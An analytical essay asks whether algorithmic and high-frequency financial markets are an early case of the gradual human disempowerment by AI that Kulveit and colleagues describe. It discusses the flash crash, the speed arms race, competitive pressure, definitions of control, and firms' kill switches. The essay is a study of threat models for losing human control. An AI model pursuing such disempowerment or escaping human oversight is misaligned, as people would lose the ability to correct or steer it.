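# Algorithmic financial markets as a precedent for gradual human disempowerment

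## What is gradual disempowerment, and why compare it with financial markets?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Writers on AI catastrophe have more often described an abrupt event in which powerful systems outmanoeuvre human institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in a 2025 conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, that ordinary, piecemeal adoption of AI could also lead to catastrophe. They had released a longer version in January 2025.

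A theory about the future of whole societies is hard to test, but financial markets offer a partial test because machines took over much of the work there early enough to leave a record of profits, accidents and rule changes. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is a form of algorithmic trading that relies on very quick reactions and holds positions only briefly. It began in the mid-1990s and, according to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), has since come to dominate markets in shares, currencies, commodities and futures around the world. *Methods Matter* (2020), a computer-science paper on trading programs, reports that the number of human traders at the point of execution fell sharply in most major capital markets over the previous fifteen years.

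### The argument, step by step

The argument starts with why today's institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is explicit alignment, in which people deliberately influence institutions by voting, choosing what to buy, instructing those who work for them and regulating those who do not. The other part is implicit alignment, which nobody has to intend. A social system tends to serve people because it cannot run without their labour and thought. Economies have needed workers and states have needed taxpayers, so both have benefited from keeping people fairly healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The lay summary of *Position* makes the strong historical claim that social systems have stayed aligned with human interests only because thriving economies, states and cultures required human participation.

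Competition then removes the requirement as machines become better or cheaper than people in almost every role, including paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship. A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better loses customers to firms that don't, and those who yield to this pressure eventually displace those who resist it. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result and without any AI system seeking power.

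Replacement weakens both kinds of alignment. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation, which weakens implicit alignment. Explicit alignment also weakens, because people without an income have little influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may worsen institutions' existing faults, because if an institution pursues something other than human welfare, a more powerful optimiser will pursue it harder.

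*Position* argues that the pressures in one system spread to others, which makes it harder for people to use one system to protect themselves from another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. States gain new influence over culture, and so over the citizens who might organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

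Much of the argument depends on the word "only" in the historical claim. If law, ownership and habit can keep an institution on course after people have stopped doing its work, the third step does not follow from the second. This makes trading an interesting case, because people have given up much of the work while the owners, courts and regulators have stayed human. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that people disagree about how serious the general danger is.

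Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence declines compared with that of machines, though people may grow richer at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, describes an extreme case in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over where civilisation goes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents a pathway, drawn from the disempowerment scenario, that ends this way, with people out of viable work and unable to afford the basics of survival.

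Trading involves only the relative kind of disempowerment. Having a program instead of a clerk quote share prices doesn't cause anyone to go hungry. Whether a given loss of influence is bad is a separate question. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly sets that question aside and allows that some human disempowerment might even be desirable. For example, a saver who lets a fund manager choose shares gives up some influence but may well be better off.

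In the January 2025 version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues list trading as one of a small number of decisions that people have already delegated to machines. They describe markets too fast for people to take part in as a future danger, and they do not claim that trading has already escaped human influence. Treating today's markets as the first instance of gradual disempowerment therefore goes further than their paper, which is the best-known account of the idea.

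### How an order reaches the market

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is £9.99 and the best offer to sell is £10.01. Someone who wants the share immediately pays £10.01, and the exchange's computer matches the order with the seller who has waited longest at that price. If the order is bigger than the quantity available at £10.01, the remainder trades at the next price up, perhaps £10.02, and so on through the book. If the book holds few offers, a large order can therefore move the price a long way in moments, without any news about the company. The process by which orders turn information and opinion into a price is called price formation.

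The waiting offers often come from a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, two pence a share in this example. When news arrives, a market maker risks having a quicker trader accept its old offers before it can cancel them. Speed protects against this, which helps to explain why machines do so much of the job. *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that high-frequency programs generally act as market makers. They reduce the cost of trading and connect buyers with sellers on different exchanges.

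Much of the money in the market belongs to people who never send an order themselves. A pension fund, for example, gives its money to a manager under a mandate, the written instructions and limits for investing it. The mandate might allow only large European companies, cap any single holding at 5 per cent, exclude tobacco and name an index against which the trustees will judge the results. The manager decides what to buy within those limits and passes the order to a broker, whose program may split it into hundreds of pieces and time each one. The fund is the manager's principal, meaning that the manager acts on its behalf. The fund's own principals are its members, who are several steps removed from the program that trades their money.

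A circuit breaker is a rule, written by people in advance and applied by a machine, that halts trading when prices move too far. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent from the previous close, share trading stops nationwide for fifteen minutes. This rule applies for most of the trading day, and separate rules pause trading in individual shares. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened, withdraw orders that no longer make sense and send new ones.

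### Tool or precursor?

On the tool reading, people still steer automated trading through firms, mandates and regulation, even if nobody follows each order. Somebody decided to trade, set the limits, paid for the program and will bear the loss if it misfires. Somebody else wrote the exchange's rules and can rewrite them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery company that does not direct its drivers at every moment but gets parcels delivered on time by setting routes, schedules and bonuses. They add that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. On this view, a pension trustee who cannot see what happens inside a millisecond has lost little control.

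Accidents don't refute the tool reading either, since tools can fail and their owners then repair or discard them. Reformers have already proposed slowing markets down by processing trades in batches, which would remove much of the advantage of speed. This proposal is a matter for ordinary rule-making, which supports the tool reading, at least until someone shows that no authority could implement it.

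The precursor reading treats automated trading as an early case of a social function running too fast and too opaquely for people to follow or steer. Each program may do what its owner asked, while thousands of them together produce a market outcome that no owner asked for and no one can correct in time. One mechanism, described in *A new sociology of humans and machines*, is that most algorithms react in similar ways to the same public information, so their actions are more closely correlated than those of human traders. Speed is another mechanism. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), Aldridge and Krawciw argued in 2017 that decision and execution within microseconds had become too fast for the periodic cycles in which firms traditionally manage risk. Firms keep the formal authority to slow down and understand their own programs, but a firm that does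 so loses to competitors that do not.

An obvious objection to treating algorithmic markets as a precursor to gradual disempowerment is that markets produced results nobody chose long before computers, and economists have usually counted this among their virtues. Anyone making the comparison therefore has to show what machines changed. The strongest candidates are speed, because events can unfold too fast for people to intervene, and the shrinking of the human workforce, whose judgement, hesitation and conscience used to influence trading.

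Supporters often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Eisenpress (2024) uses it as proof that society has already felt the dangers of handing control to algorithms. Nobody on Wall Street wanted a crash, he writes, but the algorithms "simply moved too fast for human oversight". He then extrapolates to companies that must adopt AI managers or lose to rivals that do, and to political parties in the same position.

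The crash supports only part of this. It is evidence about speed, but the forecast about managers and parties rests on competition, which the crash does not illustrate. Eisenpress writes that a trillion dollars was wiped off the market but leaves out the rebound; Chin recounts that leading indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin calls the crash a "historical precedent for gradual loss of control" but concedes that it did not reduce human autonomy. He argues more narrowly that slow adoption can prepare a sudden failure, since firms took years to move to automated trading and the collapse then took minutes. That is a reasonable lesson about fragility. But the crash is weak evidence for a theory mainly concerned with a change that nobody manages to reverse, because everybody noticed it and prices rebounded the same afternoon.

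### What would count as control

People who hold the two readings can misunderstand each other because "control" has several meanings. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone in control must also be able to revise those goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop must have enough capacity to handle the disturbances it meets, and the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. Capacity includes timing, so a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and one always has to ask who is in control and at what level.

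Bales, who writes about AI takeover, follows earlier work in defining power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money. By that definition, ownership matters more than understanding. Writers on responsibility set a stricter standard. *Meaningful human control* states two necessary conditions: the system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances (tracking), and for any action, it must be possible to identify at least one person behind it, within the system, who properly understands the situation and its effects (tracing). A trading firm could easily have power in Bales's sense and still fail the tracing condition.

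Definitions also differ on whether lapses that people recover from count. A review of the term in *All Governances Papers*, a collection from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some usages require only the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear way to regain it. The flash crash plausibly meets the first standard but does not meet the second.

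The table sets out six tests that draw on these definitions and on the disempowerment argument, with the prediction that follows from each reading.

| Test | Tool reading | Precursor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | Owners and clients choose it and can change it | People approve it, but competition leaves one viable choice |
| Who gains and loses? | Identifiable people and firms, who therefore have reason to steer | Gains follow machine speed; losses reach people with no say |
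| Who can follow events? | Staff and supervisors can explain them soon enough to correct them | Explanations come late, in part or never |
| Who can intervene? | Firms, exchanges and regulators can halt trading and rewrite rules, and do | The powers remain on paper but act too slowly or cost too much to use |
| Who can decline to take part? | Investors and firms can stay slow, or stay out, at a bearable cost | Those who decline lose their business |
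| Do the results still serve people? | Trading gets cheaper, prices stay informative and people repair faults | The market scores well on its own measures while savers and companies get less from it |

The first test applies to objectives at several levels. A program may be set to buy a million shares as cheaply as possible, while its owner wants to make a profit and a legislature wants a market that directs savings to useful companies. It is easy to find a person who approved the program's settings, but that is weak evidence. Much stronger evidence would be a case in which owners or lawmakers changed an objective at the expense of speed or profit and made the change last.

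Gains and losses also need careful interpretation, because they can reflect a shift in influence between people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an overall measure of human influence doesn't show how people share it. If a market worked only for the owners of a few dozen trading firms, it would still be in human hands, but everyone else would have lost influence over it. Concentrated profit is therefore primarily a complaint about other people rather than machines. It supports reading algorithmic markets as a precursor to gradual disempowerment only if the winners have also lost the ability to choose.

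Following events can mean watching them live or reconstructing them afterwards. Nobody can watch events that take microseconds, so a reconstruction has to arrive early enough, and in enough detail, for someone to act on it before the next event. University of York guidance on autonomous systems describes a range of human control, from direct operation through intervention or override to confidence in an "automated off switch". It counts a human as in control in all these cases, though less and less directly. A circuit breaker belongs near the automated end of that range, and its value depends on its independence from the system it stops. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined fifteen academic designs for trading with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found none that could halt trading without a call to the model.

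Evidence on whether the results serve people is mixed. *A new sociology of humans and machines* says high-frequency programs make prices more efficient, because they trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. It also warns that over longer periods they may increase volatility and uncertainty and narrow the range of strategies in the market. Savers benefit from low trading costs, but they also want other things from a market.

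The test of whether participants could decline to automate bears most directly on the competitive step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The answer will differ by role. An investor who plans to hold a share for twenty years has little need to compete over microseconds, but a market maker may have no alternative. If firms bought fast machines because they earned more with them, and could have stayed slow at modest cost, then they chose automation. If the slow firms closed or left the business, then the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues fear for society at large has already played out in one industry.

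## Which trading decisions have passed to machines, and could firms have refused?

Buying a share involves many decisions, and machines have taken over only some of them. Following one pension fund order from start to finish shows where people hand decisions to machines and which parties had any reason to compete on speed.

### One order, from saver to exchange

Suppose a hospital porter pays £200 a month into a workplace pension. He made his only decision years ago, when he joined the scheme and perhaps chose a fund. The scheme's trustees meet every few months to decide how much to hold in shares, bonds and property, and they hire a manager for each. The mandate they sign may stand for years. Within its limits, a portfolio manager studies a company for several weeks and decides to buy 400,000 of its shares at about £10 each, or £4 million in total.

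Statistical models may have informed these decisions, but people made them. An index fund is a partial exception, because the index's published rules determine which shares it holds and leave the manager little to choose.

The order then goes to a dealing desk. A human dealer takes a few minutes to choose an execution algorithm (a program that buys or sells a given quantity over time) and set its limits, such as a top price of £10.10 and completion by the close. Greenwich (2021), a research firm that surveys investors, found that the most popular strategies in 2020 were implementation shortfall, VWAP and "dark only". Implementation shortfall accounted for 20 per cent of algorithmic volume.

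VWAP stands for volume-weighted average price, the average price of the day's trades with bigger trades counting for more. If 12 per cent of a typical day's trading in the share takes place in the first half-hour, a VWAP program aims to buy 12 per cent of the order, or 48,000 shares, in that half-hour. Implementation shortfall is the gap between the price when the manager decided to buy and the average price the fund pays. If the share stood at £10.00 and the fund pays £10.03 on average, the shortfall is 3p a share, or £12,000. Buying quickly pushes the price up, but buying slowly risks the price rising for other reasons, so a program that tries to minimise the shortfall balances the two. A dark-only program sends orders only to venues that don't display them, which hides the fund's intentions from other traders.

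From this point people stop making the individual decisions. The execution algorithm sets how many shares to seek each second, and a routing program picks where to send each piece within milliseconds. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) list three destinations for an individual investor's order: an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being an exchange) or an off-exchange market maker. A fund's broker chooses from a similar list. *Analyzing Off Exchange Trading* (2021), by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, reports that 44.2 per cent of share volume so far that year had traded off the exchanges.

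Suppose one piece of 200 shares does reach an exchange and takes the best offer, at £10.01. A market maker's program posted that offer, perhaps a few milliseconds earlier, based on the prices of related shares and futures and the stock it already held. Staff at the firm chose the program's strategy and limits before the market opened, but nobody approved that particular price. If several more pieces arrive in quick succession, the program may infer that there is a large buyer and raise its offer to £10.02 within microseconds. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs orders, then applies the ranking by price and time, also within microseconds and without any discretion.

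The trustees may take three months over a decision, nearly a trillion times as long as the matching engine's ten microseconds. But more money depends on the decisions people make. If the portfolio manager has picked a bad company and its shares fall by 30 per cent, the fund loses £1.2 million, a hundred times the £12,000 shortfall on the execution. So although machines make by far the most decisions for a pension fund, people still make the ones that matter most to the porter.

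That is less true of a firm trading its own money. Atak (2011), in *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, a working paper for the UK government's Foresight project on long-term risks, separates programs that trade for clients from programs that trade their owner's capital. In a high-frequency firm, no trustee or portfolio manager has already decided that a given share is worth owning. The pension fund has delegated only how to trade, but the high-frequency firm's program also decides whether to buy, and it may sell again two seconds later.

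### From the trading floor to the order book

Traders competed on speed long before computers. Atak recounts how carrier pigeons replaced messengers on horseback, the telegraph replaced pigeons, and the telephone replaced the telegraph. But for most of the twentieth century people still did the trading, often on a crowded floor where they called out prices and signalled with their hands. Electronic order books removed the need to be there, because anyone with a connection could send an order and a computer could rank it.

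Programs took over traders' work in stages. By the 1980s they could watch a price and issue an order when it crossed a trigger. Many people blamed such programs for the crash of October 1987, which dampened enthusiasm for several years. But computing kept getting cheaper, and by the late 1990s the same money bought a machine about a hundred times as powerful. Around the turn of the millennium, firms began to let programs execute trades while people still decided whether to buy or sell. At first, firms did this to free human traders for more complicated deals, and competitive pressure had little to do with it.

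Other changes then made speed profitable. In 2001 US markets cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, which reduced market makers' margins and favoured firms that could quote cheaply in large volumes. Exchanges and brokers gave investors direct electronic access to order books. They also combined the steps from order to payment into one electronic process with no human stage.

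According to SIFMA (2020), the New York Stock Exchange is the only operator in the US share market that still combines human and electronic trading, with people involved mainly at the open and the close. When it shut its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, electronic trading continued.

The Foresight working paper also set out what its contributors expected of the following ten years. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol who wrote its technology chapter, expected the major markets to have far fewer human traders eventually, but still a significant number for the next decade or so. That forecast has held up well. *Algorithmic trading to replace humans in the stock market* (2011), a news report on the paper, made the cruder claim that algorithms would "soon replace" human decision-making about shares, but there are still portfolio managers fifteen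 years later.

The paper's economists were less certain about high-frequency trading. They saw signs that its profits were reaching a limit, and they thought new competitors, regulation or taxes might reduce them further or destroy the business model, but none of these did. Cliff also expected programs that would learn from experience with little human involvement in their design. This came true in part, as *The Future of AI in Capital Markets*, by Adrian, Mosk and Wu, describes two decades of widespread use of machine learning in trading. Overall, the forecast was good on the direction of change but too uncertain about whether high-frequency firms would last.

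### How much trading is algorithmic?

Published figures for the machines' share of trading range from under a third to three-quarters, largely because they count different things. Algorithmic trading is a broad category that includes even a pension fund's VWAP program, while high-frequency trading is much narrower. Machine learning is a separate category, defined by how a program gets its strategy rather than how fast it trades. In *More Banking Statistics*, Skinner (2010) was already complaining about this confusion, and he disputed a claim, credited to the research firm Aite Group, that high-frequency firms accounted for 73 per cent of US share volume in 2009.

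On the broad definition, the algorithmic share of US equity trading must be very high, since almost any large order passes through an execution program. A 2020 SEC staff report to Congress, as excerpted in Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*, calls the use of algorithms "pervasive", which may be less misleading than a percentage.

High-frequency trading's share of the market is harder to measure than its frequent quotation suggests. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, put it at almost half of equity volume, but public data do not identify high-frequency trading, so they trained statistical models to infer it. The share also changes with market conditions. Atak reports an estimate by the consultancy Tabb Group of 53 per cent of US trading in the first half of 2011, and an estimate of 75 per cent or more for the turbulent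 week of 4 to 10 August from Wedbush, a firm that settled trades for many high-frequency traders.

High-frequency firms' share of trading also depends on how it is measured. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so if these firms take one side of 60 trades in every 100, they take part in 60 per cent of trades but do only 30 per cent of the buying and selling. The off-exchange share varies with the measure too. SIFMA's 44.2 per cent is a share of volume, and it drops to 37.7 per cent by value and 30.1 per cent by number of trades.

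Two more sources cover other markets and later years. The Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012) is the final report of the same Foresight project. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) cites estimates for currencies and hedge funds.

| Market | Share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
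| US shares, 2010 | 61% | High-frequency trading | Tabb Group, in Atak |
| US shares, 2012 | Possibly over 60% | High-frequency trading | Government Office for Science |
| UK shares, 2012 | About 30% | High-frequency trading | Government Office for Science |
| Shares, more recent | Almost half | High-frequency trading | Ibikunle and colleagues |
| Foreign exchange, 2022 | 58% | Algorithmic trading | Bank for International Settlements, in Corgnet and colleagues |
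| Hedge funds' trades, 2021 | 53% | Trades that use algorithms | Aite, in Corgnet and colleagues |

Writers often say that machines do 60 to 70 per cent of US share trading, but they disagree about which machines. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the European Central Bank, applies the figure to algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" in the United States and other major markets. It cites *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) for the figure but does not explain how anyone separated programs that learn from programs that follow fixed rules.

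There are good reasons to doubt that 60 to 70 per cent of trading is based on machine learning. The range is close to older estimates for high-frequency trading, many of them from a time when much of that trading followed rules a person had written. If researchers must infer from indirect evidence which orders come from fast firms, they cannot directly tell which of those orders came from a learned strategy. The label "AI" is also easily applied too loosely. Foucault and colleagues themselves cite the 1987 crash as an example of trouble from early AI use, yet describe the models involved as rules-based. The figure could be right if "based on" meant only that a learned forecast was used at some stage, but it has no visible support as a measure of how much trading learning programs control. It is safer to say that algorithms are involved in most US share trading and that nobody has published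 a reliable count of the ones that learn.

### Why firms buy speed

Suppose two trading firms compete for a prize of 10. If they are equally fast, they split the prize. Otherwise, the faster firm takes all of it. Speed costs a firm 3. Each cell shows firm A's earnings, then firm B's.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A buys speed** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

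If B stays slow, A earns 7 by buying speed and 5 by not buying it. If B buys speed, A earns 2 by buying it too and nothing by staying slow. Buying is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both buy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns 2 when both could have earned 5 by staying slow. They still split the prize of 10 equally, but they have spent 6 of it on equipment.

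The result depends on the cost of speed and on how many firms can enter. A firm does better by buying speed, whether or not its rival is fast, whenever speed costs less than half the prize. With a prize of 10, neither firm would buy it at a cost of 6. At a cost of 3, three fast firms would spend 9 between them to win the 10, leaving each a profit of about 0.33. A fourth would stay out, because its entry would reduce each firm's share to 2.5, which is less than speed costs.

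Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, derive much the same trap from the way an order book works. In their model, a public signal of a share's value, such as the price of a closely related future, reaches all trading firms at the same instant. One firm posts offers to buy and sell the share. Investors arrive at random and trade with it, each paying half the spread, the gap between its two prices. When the signal jumps, that firm rushes to cancel its old offers while the others rush to trade against them, which the paper calls sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so among N equally fast firms, the one that posted the offers has only a 1 in N chance of cancelling them before another firm trades against them.

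Write h for half the spread, a for the number of investors who arrive in a day, b for the number of jumps and J for the size of a jump (the full model lets J vary). Before paying for speed, the firm posting offers earns

a × h − b × (J − h) × (N − 1)/N

and each sniper earns

b × (J − h)/N.

Firms are free to take either role, so the two must pay equally well, which gives

a × h = b × (J − h).

With 1,000 investors a day and 100 jumps of 11p each, the equation balances when h is 1p. Investors then pay £10 a day in total, and sniping is worth £10 a day. If speed costs each firm £2 a day, five firms enter. The firm posting offers collects £10 from investors and loses £8 to the other four, which gain £2 each. Each firm spends its remaining £2 on speed, so all five break even and the full £10 that investors paid is spent on speed.

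Those equations do not depend on how fast the fast firms are. If all five halve their reaction times, the jumps still occur and the prize stays the same, so the race has no natural end. Budish, Cramton and Shim found this pattern in the prices of an S&P 500 future in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from a typical gap hardly changed. They estimated the prize for this one pair at about $75 million a year.

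In the model, sniping is the only cost of posting offers, so the race accounts for the entire spread. Real market makers have other costs too. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured how much of the spread the race explains, using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only completed trades, the messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race as well as who won.

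They found about one race a minute in each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies. The most common margin between winning and losing was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth only about half the smallest price step, but together races accounted for roughly a third of the effective spread and cost the market about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Extending this to share markets worldwide gave about $5 billion a year, which is the least certain figure because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

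A laboratory experiment by Corgnet and colleagues shows the same pressure from the slow trader's side. People traded an asset whose value changed when news arrived, and in some sessions a program replaced one of the larger traders. One version of the program posted offers, as a market maker does. It raised the gains from trade from 35 to 60 per cent of the possible total, but almost all of the increase went to the program. The other version waited for news and accepted people's outdated offers before they could react. A firm choosing by profit would pick this second version because it earned 49 per cent more than the first, even though it cut the human traders' earnings and made no significant difference to the total gains.

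The advantage that programs like these have over people seems to be mostly speed. In earlier experiments that Atak describes, algorithms beat human traders when the experimenters released all the orders at once, but their lead shrank considerably when the experimenters released orders gradually.

### Who could have stayed slow?

Atak calls computer trading "almost obligatory" once events move too fast for people to intervene. For long-term investors this is an exaggeration. At half a basis point, the race costs the porter's pension fund about £200 on its £4 million purchase. Over ten years of ownership, that is negligible compared with the choice of company. The working paper acknowledges that some styles of trading are much less sensitive to delay. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, has held Coca-Cola shares since the late 1980s, and a microwave link would not have improved that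 investment. One famous survivor proves little, but index funds provide similar evidence on a far larger scale. They trade slowly and predictably, and they have grown enormously during the speed race.

Most of these slow investors do use execution algorithms, so they have stayed out of the race but still automated. They could probably have refused automation too. If algorithms handled 53 per cent of hedge funds' trades in 2021, the other 47 per cent went through without them, even though hedge funds are under more pressure to perform than pension schemes. A fund could still pay human dealers to work its orders by hand, though it would pay more and probably get slightly worse prices. Some firms may have adopted algorithms for reasons other than better results. Corgnet and colleagues describe an experiment by Asparouhova and others (2020) in which people could hand part of their trading to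 programs. They did so extensively but earned no more as a result.

Market makers had far less choice. Using the model's numbers again, a human market maker who always lost the race to cancel would collect £10 a day from investors and lose £10 a day to snipers, which would leave nothing for her wages. By 2012, according to the Government Office for Science, high-frequency traders provided most of the market making in shares and futures. A firm could decline to buy speed, but it then had to find another business, and a faster firm took its place. The competitive step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument did happen here, to one occupation within one industry.

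Exchanges could change the reward for speed, which no trading firm could do. In the two-firm example, if an exchange split the 10 equally regardless of speed, neither firm would gain by being faster, and both would keep their 5. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose something close to this. Their frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals gains only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or one time in a thousand. Corgnet and colleagues cite two supporting laboratory experiments. In one, batch auctions improved both liquidity and price efficiency. In the other, a delay for everyone except market makers' programs discouraged investment in speed.

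Some exchanges have tried such designs, with mixed results. IEX, which became a US exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update certain resting orders before a fast trader reaches them. It has stayed in business, with a few per cent of the market. NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange's group, introduced a similar delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in periodic batches for many years, most recently every few seconds, and this worked well for a substantial national market. It switched to continuous trading in March 2020 to match other exchanges.

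An exchange could lose business by refusing to automate. In the mid-1990s LIFFE, the London futures exchange, had most of the trade in futures on German government bonds and ran it on a traditional floor. An electronic exchange in Frankfurt offered the same contract at lower cost, and by the end of 1998 practically all of the trade had moved there. LIFFE later closed its own floor. Electronic trading was plainly cheaper for customers than floor trading, though, so this case doesn't show that they would leave an exchange that declined to reward traders for being a few microseconds faster.

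The income exchanges earn from the speed race may explain more of why it persists. They sell fast data feeds and rent out space for trading firms' computers beside their own, so an exchange that ended the race would lose some of its best customers' spending. Budish, Lee and Shim make this argument in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, and they conclude that exchanges have too little incentive to adopt a better design even where one would work. A government could require slower matching on every exchange at once, so that none would lose business to a faster domestic rival.

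## Do trading firms control the algorithms they own?

A market maker may still control its fast machines even if it had little choice about buying them. Its staff can limit what a program trades, monitor it and switch it off. Trading firms are secretive, so most of what outsiders know about how well these controls work comes from a few sociologists the firms let in and from regulators who investigated after something went wrong.

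### Inside the firms

Christian Borch, Bo Hee Min and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020. Most were at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading, mainly in Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam, but the team also interviewed brokers, exchange officials, regulators and investors. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) combines these interviews with a close study of one London firm, Tyler Capital.

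Firms control their programs in broadly similar ways. Before a strategy goes live, staff test it on past data to see how it would have performed. They then let it trade small amounts, which they increase gradually. Many firms also use stop-loss orders, which close a position automatically once its loss reaches a preset level. If the market is under severe stress, staff can use a kill switch, which immediately cancels all the firm's outstanding orders.

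Firms also check the data their programs receive. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who has studied the cables and microwave links behind high-frequency trading, found that firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange but also take a slower official feed that combines all the exchanges. They use the official feed to check the fast data rather than to trade. A mismatch means their programs may be acting on wrong prices.

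People in these firms understand their own programs much better than they understand the market. Most trading programs still follow instructions that a person wrote, so a firm can usually predict what its own program will do when, for example, buy orders pile up. But many other programs react to the same order book and to one another, and the combined result is often unpredictable even when each program is simple. A firm also can't see its rivals' strategies, or their stop-loss orders, which stay hidden until the price reaches them. Several researchers, including Ann-Christina Lange, have studied this kind of ignorance in trading firms.

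Tyler Capital has about 50 staff and trades its own money, mostly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, using strategies that a machine-learning system finds in data. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, some several times, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents.

One of those documents was a report on an incident in February 2017, when a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler relied on to reach the United States. The network company had laid them far apart so that one accident would not cut both. Tyler's program continued to trade because it ran on a server beside the exchange's computers in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer follow its orders closely. After an automatic alert, the head of trading consulted engineers, the network company and the exchange, and tried a slower monitoring tool that the exchange provided.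 He decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch. This took almost half an hour. The cables were working again about twelve hours later, and staff then checked every order and reviewed their own response.

Firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler's managers used theirs while the program was trading normally, because they couldn't watch it closely enough, and they gave up the chance of profit in that market until the connection returned. This supports the view that the algorithm is a tool, since the firm put oversight ahead of profit. The half-hour delay is less reassuring, since Chin, Chiodo and colleagues count timing as part of control, and a program that reacts in microseconds can do a great deal in that time. Min and Borch expect most firms to react much faster to a fault in the trading itself.

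In autumn 2018, Tyler also hired a US law firm to simulate a disaster in which Tyler's strategies interacted badly, built up enormous positions and set off a panic while its monitoring was faulty. Engineers had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers then questioned staff as a regulator would.

Tyler is an unusual firm, though. It allowed the researchers to use its name, and its managers hoped to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch compared what people at different levels told them with the documents and their own observations, and came to believe the firm's commitment was genuine. They also say Tyler has probably gone further than most competitors. The study is therefore better evidence of how much control a firm can have than of how much most firms have.

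### Can a well-run firm prevent accidents?

Min and Borch use their fieldwork to examine two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling will have serious accidents however well people run them. Complex interaction means that events can unfold in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't understand quickly. Tight coupling means that each part's output feeds straight into the next part, with too little slack for people to intervene in time. Small faults in such a system will eventually combine into a large accident, and safety devices may make one more likely because they add parts that can interact.

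Research on high-reliability organisations gives more reason for optimism. It began with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that run for years with few accidents. The researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list five habits that such organisations share. Staff look for small failures and report them, resist simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most relevant expertise take charge, whatever their rank. Tyler's response to the severed cables fits this description well.

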